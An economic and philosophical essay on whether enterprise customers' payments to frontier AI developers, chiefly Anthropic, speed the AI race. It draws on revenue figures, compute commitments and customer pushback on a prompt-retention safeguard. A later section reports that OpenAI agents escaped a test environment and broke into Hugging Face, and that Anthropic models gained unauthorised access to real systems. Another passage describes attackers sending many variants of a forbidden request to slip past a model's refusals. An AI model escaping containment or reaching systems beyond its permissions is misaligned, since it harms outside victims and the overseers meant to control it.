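Developers buy computing in large lumps, much as the butcher buys crates. Suppose one orders it in blocks that cost $1 billion a year, and that:

- it orders one more block for every extra $1 billion of yearly revenue;
- customers have no idea how close its revenue is to the next threshold;
- nobody replaces a customer who leaves;
- the developer goes by revenue alone, however much its investors offer.

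A customer that pays $10 million a year then has a 1% chance of tipping a $1 billion block by leaving, so its expected effect is $10 million of computing. The company with 50 programmers has a chance of about 1 in 2,000 and an expected effect of $514,000. On these assumptions, each customer's expected effect equals what it pays.

The largest customers don't need to estimate the chance that their choice makes a difference. Going by the nine-month figures in Financial Express, Anthropic's top five customers pay an average of about $2.2 billion a year each. If a customer of that size left, the developer would order at least two fewer blocks. The smallest of the five may pay much less than the average.

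The first assumption overstates the effect, because computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, The Indian Express reports. At that ratio, a developer would order a block for about every $1.8 billion of revenue. The $10 million customer's chance of changing an order would drop to 0.55%, and its expected effect to $5.5 million. The average top-five customer would still change the order by at least one block.

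A buffer can change these results much more. Suppose the developer has enough slack to ignore small changes, and adjusts its order only when yearly revenue crosses $50 billion, $60 billion or another multiple of $10 billion, and then by ten blocks at once. Outsiders expect revenue of $55 billion, halfway between two triggers. Their forecast errors follow a bell curve, so that about two-thirds of the time revenue lands within the range given in the table. Here is the effect if a $10 million customer leaves:

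| Developer's ordering and the customer's knowledge | Chance of tipping an order | Size of the order | Expected change in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slack, position unknown | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Slack, revenue predictable to within $1 billion | 1 in 34 million | $10 billion | $300 |
| Slack, revenue predictable to within $2 billion | 1 in 5,700 | $10 billion | $1.75 million |
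| Slack, revenue predictable to within $5 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $9.9 million |

When revenue is predictable, the buffer removes nearly all of the effect. If revenue were predictable to within $1 billion, even a top-five customer's exit would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of changing an order. But with a forecast error of $5 billion, the buffer barely changes the average effect.

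Frontier AI looks more like the bottom row than like Richard's T-shirts. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to figures in Financial Express, and an outsider would do very well to predict next year's total to within $5 billion. The argument from uncertainty is therefore stronger for AI than for chicken. The comparison among a million purchases is weaker, because only a few developers place the orders, and a buffer at one of them could keep the choices of thousands of customers from affecting its orders.

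It is less clear that a large loss of revenue would quickly change what a developer builds. According to Zvi, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, so it could lose any one customer and still pay its bills. It has also promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $252 billion for computing "regardless of actual usage", so losing a customer now wouldn't cancel those orders.

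But Anthropic keeps making new commitments to buy computing. It had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable computing commitments at the end of 2025, and its long-term commitments passed $417 billion early the next year, according to Business Standard. The amended prospectus of November 2026 put purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. The three figures don't cover the same contracts, but they show how often the company decides to buy more. The Indian Express explains that Anthropic must book much of this capacity years before it knows how much customers will use, so it has to estimate demand, and current sales are an obvious guide. A customer who leaves this year is more likely to affect computing that arrives in 2028 than computing that is running now.

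Buyers who get a developer's AI through another company may have less effect on the developer's income. ServiceNow, for example, has reportedly promised OpenAI revenue, so OpenAI may receive the same sum until the deal ends even if a ServiceNow client stops using the AI features. When a direct customer who pays by use cuts back, the developer's income falls.

### When another customer takes the capacity

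All these calculations assume that nobody replaces the customer who leaves. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, argues that replacement is a separate reason one person's choice can make no difference, and that the expected-value reply can't answer it. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is George, a chemist who considers a job developing chemical weapons. The job has a large effect on the world, but George's refusal makes no difference because another chemist would do the same work. There is no hidden threshold that his refusal might cross.

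When one person cuts back, others usually make up only part of the difference. Venkatesh gives the example of a scheme in which firms must buy permits to emit carbon dioxide. If one person uses less carbon, her suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms can buy and use the spare ones. But some emissions need no permit, so cutting a tonne still lowers the total, though probably by less than a tonne.

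Computing for AI can be scarce in the same way. When Anthropic runs short, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more for capacity elsewhere, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. A customer who leaves then frees capacity that others already want, so the effect of leaving depends on what those others will pay.

Suppose a developer sells all its capacity for $50 billion a year and a $10 million customer leaves. If other customers are waiting to buy at the current price, they take the freed capacity and revenue stays the same. If nobody is waiting, the developer has to cut its price to sell that capacity. Say that customers buy 2% more for every 1% off the price. The customer who left used 0.02% of capacity, so a 0.01% price cut is enough. That cut applies to all $50 billion of sales and costs the developer $5 million. The developer therefore loses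 half of what the customer used to pay and recovers the other half from people who use more AI because it is cheaper. If customers were less sensitive to price, the loss would be larger.

In practice, no developer would change its price list over $10 million. Developers change prices in steps, so the $5 million is an average over many possible exits, just as the one chicken is in the butcher example.

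When a customer leaves, the developer may later order less computing, even if a waiting customer takes its place. If the departing customer was spending $10 million, the replacement shortens the queue by that amount. A developer that uses the length of the queue to decide how much computing to order next will then order a little less. Replacement therefore delays the effect of leaving until supply catches up with demand. It cancels the effect only if chips and electricity stay scarce for so long that developers always buy all they can get.

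A buyer who cancels in the hope of slowing the next model could slightly speed it up at first. A developer uses computers both to serve customers and to build new models. If a customer leaves and nobody takes its place, the developer may use the freed computers for training, since it still has to pay for them under a non-cancellable contract. Over a longer period, however, it has $10 million a year less to spend.

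Rival developers can replace each other too. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's account, describes a contract under which Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could quickly drop this large block of computing if its revenue fell. But SpaceX owns xAI, which could use the freed computers to train Grok. Customers whose departure led Anthropic to end the contract might slow Anthropic without slowing the industry, and would have moved computing from the developer with the best safety ratings to one of the worst.

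Combining these factors into one number would require an estimate like the 0.76 for chickens, and there is nothing comparable for frontier AI. If other customers replaced 80% of the lost revenue, and the developer would have spent 55% of the remainder on computing, the $10 million customer's exit would reduce spending on computing by $1.1 million on average. If other customers permanently replaced all of the revenue, the exit would have no effect on that spending.

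Even if other customers replace most of the money a buyer withdraws, its exit can still matter when the possible harm is large. Suppose that ending the $40 billion that organisations spend on Anthropic and OpenAI would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, and that every dollar counted equally. A $10 million customer accounts for 1 in 4,000 of those dollars, so its exit would lower the chance by 1 in 400,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save 20,000 lives on average, or 1,000 if other customers replaced 95% of the money.

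These numbers are invented, and the one percentage point is the hardest to defend. Someone who thinks a slower race would be no safer would use zero instead, and someone who expects less careful developers to gain would use a negative number. A buyer who believes the warnings of catastrophe can't dismiss its own effect just because the chance is small, though many people distrust any method that multiplies a tiny chance by an enormous harm.

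### Reasons that don't depend on making a difference

If buffers and replacement removed the whole effect, a developer could free its customers from responsibility by being more reckless. Budolfson points out that factory farmers could raise so many more animals than they can sell that no single purchase would have any chance of affecting the number. A morality based only on each act's consequences would then permit people to buy the meat, because the farmers had made their own conduct worse. Similarly, a developer that bought more computing than it needed under contracts it couldn't cancel would make its customers' payments look harmless. This is a reason to doubt the first step of the inefficacy objection, which says that a buyer has a reason to stop only if stopping might reduce the danger.

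The philosopher Julia Nefsky rejects that step. In a case that Venkatesh describes, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be shared among ten thousand men suffering from thirst in the desert. One pint gives each man about a drop, too little for him to feel. Nefsky thinks a donor can help relieve the men's thirst even though no single pint makes a difference.

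Kagan would deny that many acts can together cause harm when none of them makes a perceptible difference. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, none of which makes a difference that the victim can feel. If that were so, the victim would report the same pain after each switch as before it, and would still report none when all 1,000 were on. Since he would be in pain by then, at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. Nefsky replies that this argument is a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and doesn't prove that such a switch exists. Frontier AI customers can mostly set this dispute aside, because orders for computing have exact sizes, so some particular loss of revenue must change an order.

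Nefsky's idea of helping still applies to these buyers. Roughly, she thinks an act can help bring about a result if the result is still undecided and might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. A slower race is such a result if lower revenue would slow it. A company that stops paying could then be helping even if losing its contract would not make a difference on its own. But Nefsky's account leaves open how strong the reason to help is, so it doesn't settle whether the owner of a small software company should risk her business. It also gives the owner little reason to refuse if many other customers are waiting to take her place, unless so many of them also refuse that no replacements are left.

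Other reasons for refusing to buy don't depend on the refusal having an effect, so buffers don't weaken them. In *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making*, Chignell lists several, including complicity, the symbolic value of standing with the good, and the idea that a person can be a joint cause of a harm that would have happened anyway.

Chignell is more interested in how people keep to such a duty. He imagines a consumer called Hope who believes it is wrong to buy certain products whatever the effect, but who gets discouraged when she sees how little difference stopping makes, and starts buying again. Immanuel Kant also worried that good people would become discouraged when they saw their efforts fail. He thought they needed to trust in God to keep going, and that this need could justify their faith, since nobody could prove or disprove that God exists.

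Chignell's version replaces God with other people. Hope can't reasonably believe that her choice will cause many others to abstain, because she doesn't have a large following. But she may take her choice as evidence of what others might do. If an ordinary person with an ordinary weakness for the product can give it up for moral reasons, others who see the same reasons may do so too. Chignell thinks this evidence is too weak to support a belief that they will, but that she may still trust that they will if she needs that trust to do what is right.

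This trust would be easier to justify for an enterprise buyer in one respect, because Anthropic has thousands of large customers, many with similar boards, rivals and legal advice. If one bank finds that its marketing department can do without a frontier model, another bank's probably could too. But most evidence suggests that companies will keep buying, since Anthropic's existing customers are spending far more than they did a year ago. Chignell's argument also supports only a board that has itself refused, which can treat its own choice as evidence that similar boards will refuse. If a board keeps paying and hopes others will stop, its own choice is evidence that they will keep buying.

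## How far customer revenue pays for the race

The estimates of how one customer's leaving would affect the race assumed that a developer buys computing based on its revenue, however much investors offer. Some people who fear AI but still pay for a chatbot reject that assumption because they think frontier developers aren't short of money. If a developer wants another $1 billion for training, they argue, it can sell $1 billion worth of shares. A subscription then only lets existing shareholders keep a slightly larger part of the company, and the training goes ahead either way.

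Others reply that investors provide the money only because they expect customers to pay far more later. Revenue pays a developer's running costs, but it also raises the developer's share price and makes suppliers and lenders more willing to commit to data centres years ahead. Rivals learn from sales that a market exists, and developers can learn from customers' use where their models fail. Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence of how much each of these effects matters.

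### What customers have paid for so far

Anthropic's customers paid for about a third of the company's operating costs in the first half of 2025 and nearly all of them a year later. The last row of this table compares revenue with total operating costs. The estimates of computing for training come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
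|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Computing to serve paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Share of operating costs that revenue covered | 35% | 96% |

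For each dollar of revenue in 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on running Claude for paying customers and at least 36 cents on computing for training, research and its own staff's use of Claude. Sales, marketing and partner fees took about another 20 cents. If a typical customer pays $10 million a year, Anthropic spends about $1.5 million serving it and $2 million selling to it, which leaves about $6.5 million for training, salaries and everything else. The $6.5 million is a better measure of the customer's contribution to the race than the full $10 million, because Anthropic would save most of the other costs if the customer left.

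Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the 36 cents goes to training alone. The investor Gavin Baker put training at 75% of computing spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, while Tom's Hardware estimated that training, research and internal use together made up at least 66%.

Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the same six months was an accounting charge rather than money spent, so the loss doesn't prove that investors were paying for everything. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts the charge at $72.4 billion. It arose because Anthropic had borrowed from investors who could take shares instead of repayment, and their right to those shares gained value as the company did.

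People who think developers have plenty of money can point to Anthropic's unspent cash. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only $9.4 billion. Customers had paid it about $21.3 billion since 2023. Leaving aside interest and the timing of payments, customers supplied roughly two-thirds of everything Anthropic had spent. However, most of their money arrived in 2026, and investors funded the company while it was building its first models.

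Because of its cash pile, Anthropic also didn't need revenue from its customers to keep training in 2026, and could have carried on with the models it was already training even if its five largest customers had all left together. At the rate of the first half of the year, the $131.7 billion would have paid for about 11 years of computing for training, research and internal use. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that the interest came to more than $1 billion in six months.

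### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Tom's Hardware added up the future spending in the computing deals named in Anthropic's October prospectus and got $782–807 billion, a mixture of minimum payments, upper limits and estimates. Anthropic's November total of $895.4 billion leaves out $150–175 billion that it may have to pay under deals without a fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

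About $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that more than $450 billion falls due by 2030 and the rest by 2045. Anthropic held $131.8 billion at the end of September and raised $117.6 billion, before fees, by selling shares in November. These sums total about $250 billion. Without other income, Anthropic would be at least $200 billion short by the end of 2030, even if it paid no salaries and signed no new deals.

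Lenders and new investors could cover part of the gap for a while, but they want their money back with a profit. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars a year for the computing deals to pay off. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in the next 12 months.

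Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that a developer could go bankrupt if it bought enough computing for tenfold yearly growth and its revenue grew only fivefold, Hindustan Times reports. A company that could always sell more shares wouldn't need to worry about that. Anthropic has since raised enough money to survive one bad year, but not several.

Expected revenue also helps AI companies raise money before any customer has paid. Hindustan Times describes one arrangement in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. The lenders count on Anthropic to pay the rent for years, which it can do only if it keeps attracting customers or investors still expect it to.

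Once Anthropic has signed a computing contract, though, it usually has to pay even if it loses customers. About 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in commitments was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The main exception is a cancellable deal with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion.

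### What revenue does to the price of shares

Investors in a developer are betting on its future customers. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's pre-listing valuation of $965 billion implied revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. If customer demand seems weaker, investors should pay less for the shares, so the developer raises less money for training from each share it sells.

In early October 2026, investors expected Anthropic to list at about $2 trillion. On 14 October, Anthropic told them that its revenue had grown 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. According to CNA's *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*, some investors then discussed a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the slower growth had disappointed those investors.

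Other things changed besides revenue. Asianet Newsable reports that a fund of chip companies' shares fell for an eighth day in a row on 15 October, so the fall had begun before Anthropic's briefing. Inflation had come in higher than expected, and investors were worried about how much AI companies were borrowing. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) also mentions rising borrowing costs and bond yields. Zvi notes that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's value by only about 4% on the revenue news, because traders already knew that it had had a rough quarter. For a $2 trillion company, 4% is $80 billion. The revenue slowdown probably caused a larger loss than $80 billion, since traders had priced in some of it beforehand, but the whole $500 billion is too much to blame on it.

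The market reaction to confusion over OpenAI's run rate, which was corrected from $70 billion to $50 billion, is further evidence that revenue matters. Asianet Newsable reports that the confusion unsettled chip shares and the wider Nasdaq, although OpenAI's actual sales hadn't changed.

Expectations for Anthropic's valuation fell again in November. After the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4% on 5 November, investors discussed $1.2–1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion with all potential shares counted. The shares closed their first day, 19 November, at $97.17. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic a Millionaire-Maker Stock at These Valuations?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion in the end from the public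 sale and $26 billion from a private sale to business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The size of that sale supports the claim about dilution for valuation changes of around $500 billion. To raise $117.6 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic had to sell just under 8% of itself. At $2 trillion, it would have sold just under 6%. The lower valuation therefore left earlier shareholders with about two percentage points less of the company, but Anthropic could still raise the same amount for training.

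They are wrong about larger ones. If Anthropic had been worth $150 billion, it would have had to sell more than three-quarters of itself to raise the same sum, and few founders or existing investors would agree to that. If most customers were leaving, new investors might value it even lower. A developer can replace one customer's money by selling a few more shares, but it can't replace all its customers' money that way, because the high share price depends on investors expecting the customers to stay.

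Share prices also move too much for anyone to notice one customer's effect on them. Anthropic's shares fell from a high of $115.10 on the first day to $73.85 the next week, then rose back above $110 by early December, all before the company reported another quarter's revenue.

### What rivals and developers learn from sales

Anthropic's sales help its rivals raise money too. An analyst quoted by Cyprus Mail expected Anthropic's listing to set a benchmark for valuing other leading developers and to affect confidence in the companies that finance data centres. The Paypers reports that two sources told Reuters OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic listed. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion and told those investors that its growth had sped up after it released GPT-6 Astra.

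When a buyer chooses Claude to help the company it considers more careful win, its payments strengthen Anthropic, but they also add to the evidence that businesses will pay for frontier AI, which OpenAI can show to its own investors. How much they add is unknown. Investors had plenty of evidence of demand by the end of 2026, so one more contract mattered less than the first large ones.

Customers also supply information by using the models. Even where a contract bars training on a customer's documents, a developer can learn from complaints, feature requests and where spending is growing. Much of Anthropic's growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, and seeing this gives a developer a reason to make its next model better at those tasks.

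No developer publishes what this feedback is worth, so it can't support a strong conclusion. But it weakens the case for free use as a way to avoid supporting a developer, because a person who switches from a paid account to a free one stops paying but may still help the developer improve its models.

### Which developers depend on AI customers

Anthropic depends on customer revenue most. It has no older business to fund it, its customers already cover nearly all its running costs, and its computing deals make sense only if customers pay it several times more in future. Its cash protects it from a sudden loss of sales in 2027 but not from a lasting one.

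OpenAI relies more on investors than Anthropic does. It expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and reportedly forecast that by 2030 it would spend about $280 billion more than it took in. Raising that much at once would require selling about 18% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or about 31% at half that valuation. Losing a customer would therefore remove a smaller share of OpenAI's current budget than of Anthropic's, but a broad loss of confidence in its sales would hurt OpenAI sooner because it still has more money to raise.

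Google's AI customers matter much less to its training budget, because it can pay for training from its advertising profits. According to Understanding AI, it was one of only two companies outside banking that held more cash than Anthropic in June. By October it had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more. If every business stopped buying Gemini, Google would have less reason to build better models, but it could still afford them and would still want them for its search engine.

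Meta also makes most of its money from advertising, yet in October it was trying to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever. So even a company with huge advertising profits may want more money for AI than it earns. Its investors may not care much whether businesses buy Meta's models, though, since better AI could also increase its advertising revenue.

xAI can draw on SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and on Anthropic's customers. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computers, by Tom's Hardware's figures. That is about $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Google is also due at least $114.5 billion from Anthropic by 2033.

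Advertisers should be counted too. A retailer that spends $5 million a year on Google and Meta advertisements but buys none of their AI probably pays more towards training their models than a law firm with a $100,000 Gemini contract.

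## Whether customers push developers towards safety or towards speed

Customers influence a developer by what they ask for as well as by how much they pay. Customers who reward careful testing could make the race safer, even though their money also pays for more computing, while those who reward whoever releases the best model first add to the pressure to hurry.

Buyers guard against wrong answers and leaked files for their own sake, but they have much less reason to pay to reduce risks to other people, who would get most of the benefit. Suppose a developer could delay a model by two months for extra tests that would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over eight billion people. A company with 10,000 staff would receive about $12,500 of that benefit. If waiting cost it $50,000 in lost savings, it would rather have the model now. Ten thousand such customers would together lose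 $500 million, a twentieth of the harm that the tests would prevent, yet each would have a reason to complain about the delay.

Buyers sometimes protect other people when they protect themselves. A bank that asks an AI agent to repair its payments software doesn't want the agent to break into another company's computers, because the bank could end up in court. If the bank pays more for an agent that does only what it is authorised to do, outsiders benefit too. But the bank can also protect itself by limiting what the agent can reach, which doesn't make the agents a developer runs in its own tests any safer.

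Buyers may want a model to answer a request that outsiders would want it to refuse. A question about how to get into a computer system may come from a bank's security team or from a thief, and a model that refuses both protects outsiders but leaves the bank without help. Anthropic deals with this partly by selling the same underlying model in two forms. Fable, which has extra safeguards on hacking and biology, is open to businesses generally, while Mythos goes only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic has acknowledged complaints about its safeguards, though it's unclear how many were about refusals.

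### How customers changed a safeguard

The best-documented conflict is over keeping records of customers' prompts and the answers they receive. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers on its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and each prompt in a spying campaign may look harmless on its own.

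Anthropic's data retention rule mainly protected the targets of such attacks, most of whom have no contract with Anthropic, while customers bore the inconvenience. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms said privacy rules kept them from using the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. In August, OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts. Anthropic gave in and dropped the rule at the start of September, less than three months after introducing it.

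Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which lets the records stay in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and sends any warning to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to look at the records. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks.

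This may be a better safeguard than the first, because companies that had avoided the new models can use them with some monitoring. It looks weaker against a customer whose managers are behind the misuse, since they may be the ones who receive the warning. The replacement wasn't ready in September, and until it was, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention, although it still maintained that effective detection required stored data. The added risk may have been small if Anthropic chose those customers carefully, but it accepted a gap in its monitoring to satisfy them.

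Some customers had supported the original rule. In June, Anthropic published praise for it from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. In September, Stripe praised the replacement because it let Stripe keep the logs in its own cloud account. Endorsements like these don't show which safeguard a customer would choose if it had to pay for one.

As with copyright protection, the customers who objected to the rule wanted something for themselves. There is no sign that they have pressed as hard for a measure that protects only other people.

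### Why buyers gain from a fast race

Anthropic's dependence on releases less than six months old shows that customers move quickly to new models. Many customers also pay several developers, so they can easily shift to whichever one is ahead. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the firms using Anthropic or OpenAI use both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers switched from another vendor.

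Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consultancy West Monroe, has moved clients between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He says in TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* that models constantly overtake one another, so the choice depends on cost, risk and the difficulty of switching. He also sees executives buying the best tools "out of fear of missing out". Dion Hinchliffe of Futurum Research, in the same article, thinks technology chiefs want suppliers whose principles hold up under political pressure. Both may be right, since a company can value a dependable supplier and still leave it for a better model.

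Using several suppliers can also reflect caution. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median enterprise in a VentureBeat survey ran three platforms for coordinating AI agents, partly because enterprises didn't fully trust any vendor's security.

Buyers also have a selfish reason to want the race to continue. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding start-up Amp and has long bought from Anthropic, told an interviewer that a single winner could "push around and stomp their customers", The Decoder reports. Close competition gives a buyer like Slack lower prices and other suppliers to switch to. Other buyers feel they have to keep up. Will Wilson, who runs the software company Antithesis, told Semafor that companies must use the developers' products "to stay in the race", even though this hands their intellectual property to a possible competitor.

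On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). It's hard to tell how most customers felt about this. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that some were alarmed, but also that the pledges had made people outside Silicon Valley and Washington more alert to the risks of AI. The alarmed customers may therefore have been afraid of the technology rather than impatient for the next model.

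Other customers have pushed for speed in court. Six days after the pledges, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions, though they don't object to one company slowing down on its own. Four people can't speak for millions of subscribers, and even their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all". But they treat slower progress as an injury to customers, while most of the people a slowdown might protect aren't customers.

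Perplexity and Cohere, two smaller AI companies, also criticised a slowdown, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). They compete with the largest developers and fear that a freeze would protect those companies' lead, so their objections are weak evidence of what enterprise buyers want.

Customers who slow down often do so to save money. Quartz (2026) reports that Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months and then introduced spending tiers for some tools. It also cites a consultant who said some of his clients were waiting 12 to 18 months before making major commitments. A developer that loses sales this way has a reason to cut prices or offer cheaper models, but no particular reason to test its next model more carefully.

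### How customers reacted to the break-ins

Two sets of incidents in 2026 gave customers an obvious reason to object to developers' carelessness. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The victims were outsiders, and the agents were working for the developers rather than for customers.

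After the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), guidance for organisations that run agents, published on 27 July. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive urged companies with significant OpenAI partnerships to press it for more details about how the agents had escaped. This pressure would also help outsiders if OpenAI published its answers. According to Fortune (2026), later investigations still did not establish why OpenAI hadn't had better monitoring.

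Most of the advice to customers was about protecting themselves from AI agents. National Law Review's *“Rogue” AI Agents* recommends that buyers limit what an agent can reach, negotiate audit rights and notice of incidents, and make the vendor accept more liability. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), executives at technology resellers and vendors warn that businesses can't assume a developer's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't address the developer's training and testing.

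Companies were already doing much of this. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) cites a survey of 500 enterprises, published before the break-ins by the technology company Infosys and HfS Research. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering company QBurst, told Das and Aryan that most enterprises should use cheaper, less capable models for now. If many companies followed his advice, they would weaken demand for the newest models, whatever their reasons.

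Businesses did not generally retreat from AI after the incidents. The share of American businesses on Ramp that pay for AI rose from 50.6% in April (VentureBeat, 2026) to 56.8% in the data Ramp Economics Lab updated in October. Adoption might have risen faster without the break-ins, and the total doesn't show whether customers switched between developers.

No large company appears to have publicly cancelled or suspended a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic because its models endangered outsiders, though some may have done so quietly. Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* describes big customers renegotiating their yearly contracts in the autumn of 2026, but a customer can renegotiate for many reasons. The clearest cases of large customers pulling back over safety were responses to safety measures. Microsoft limited its use of Fable because of a rule meant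 to catch misuse, and the American government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on military use.

### Whether Anthropic's new customers were buying safety

Early in 2026, businesses buying AI for the first time shifted sharply towards Anthropic, the developer with the best safety ratings. By mid-March, Anthropic received more than 73% of their spending, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), which draws on Ramp's customer data. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had split this spending evenly, and in early December OpenAI had led by 60 to 40. If these firms chose Anthropic because it was careful, they were already rewarding developers for safety.

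Some evidence supports that explanation. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety gave corporate buyers some assurance that its models were less risky than its competitors'. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, argues in *How did Anthropic do it?* that performance alone can't explain the shift. He considered OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Code, and it was cheaper. Yet Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for first-time buyers, even though it limited customers' usage.

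Kharazian suggests that Claude had become fashionable, helped by the backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. But the backlash can't have started the shift, because it came at the end of February, when Anthropic had already caught up among new buyers. *The Great AI Switching*, a set of charts based on Ramp data, puts the turning point in September 2025, when OpenAI's share of new buyers fell from 77% to 68% in one month.

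Anthropic also kept gaining customers after it dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February. The share of all businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose from 24.4% in February to 34.4% in April. If many buyers had chosen the company for that pledge, some should have left or stayed away. But publicity from its clash with the Pentagon, which peaked three days later, may have hidden any loss.

Claude Code is more likely than a preference for safety to be the main reason Anthropic overtook OpenAI in payments from U.S. businesses. Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) attributes the change to Claude Code, and the pattern across industries fits that explanation. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that in March, 63% of software and other information firms on Ramp paid Anthropic and 54% paid OpenAI. Anthropic had smaller leads in finance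 and professional services, and OpenAI led in every other industry. A general preference for safety should have helped Anthropic in more industries, whereas a good coding tool would help most among firms that write software.

In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian lists the cost of Anthropic's models, poor service and competition from a cheaper Codex as threats to its lead, but doesn't mention a lapse in safety. Ramp's sample leans towards technology firms backed by venture capital, which already tended to like Anthropic's products, so its figures may overstate the shift to Anthropic across American business. Payment records also can't show why a firm chose one developer, and a firm that cared about safety may have been thinking only of its own data.

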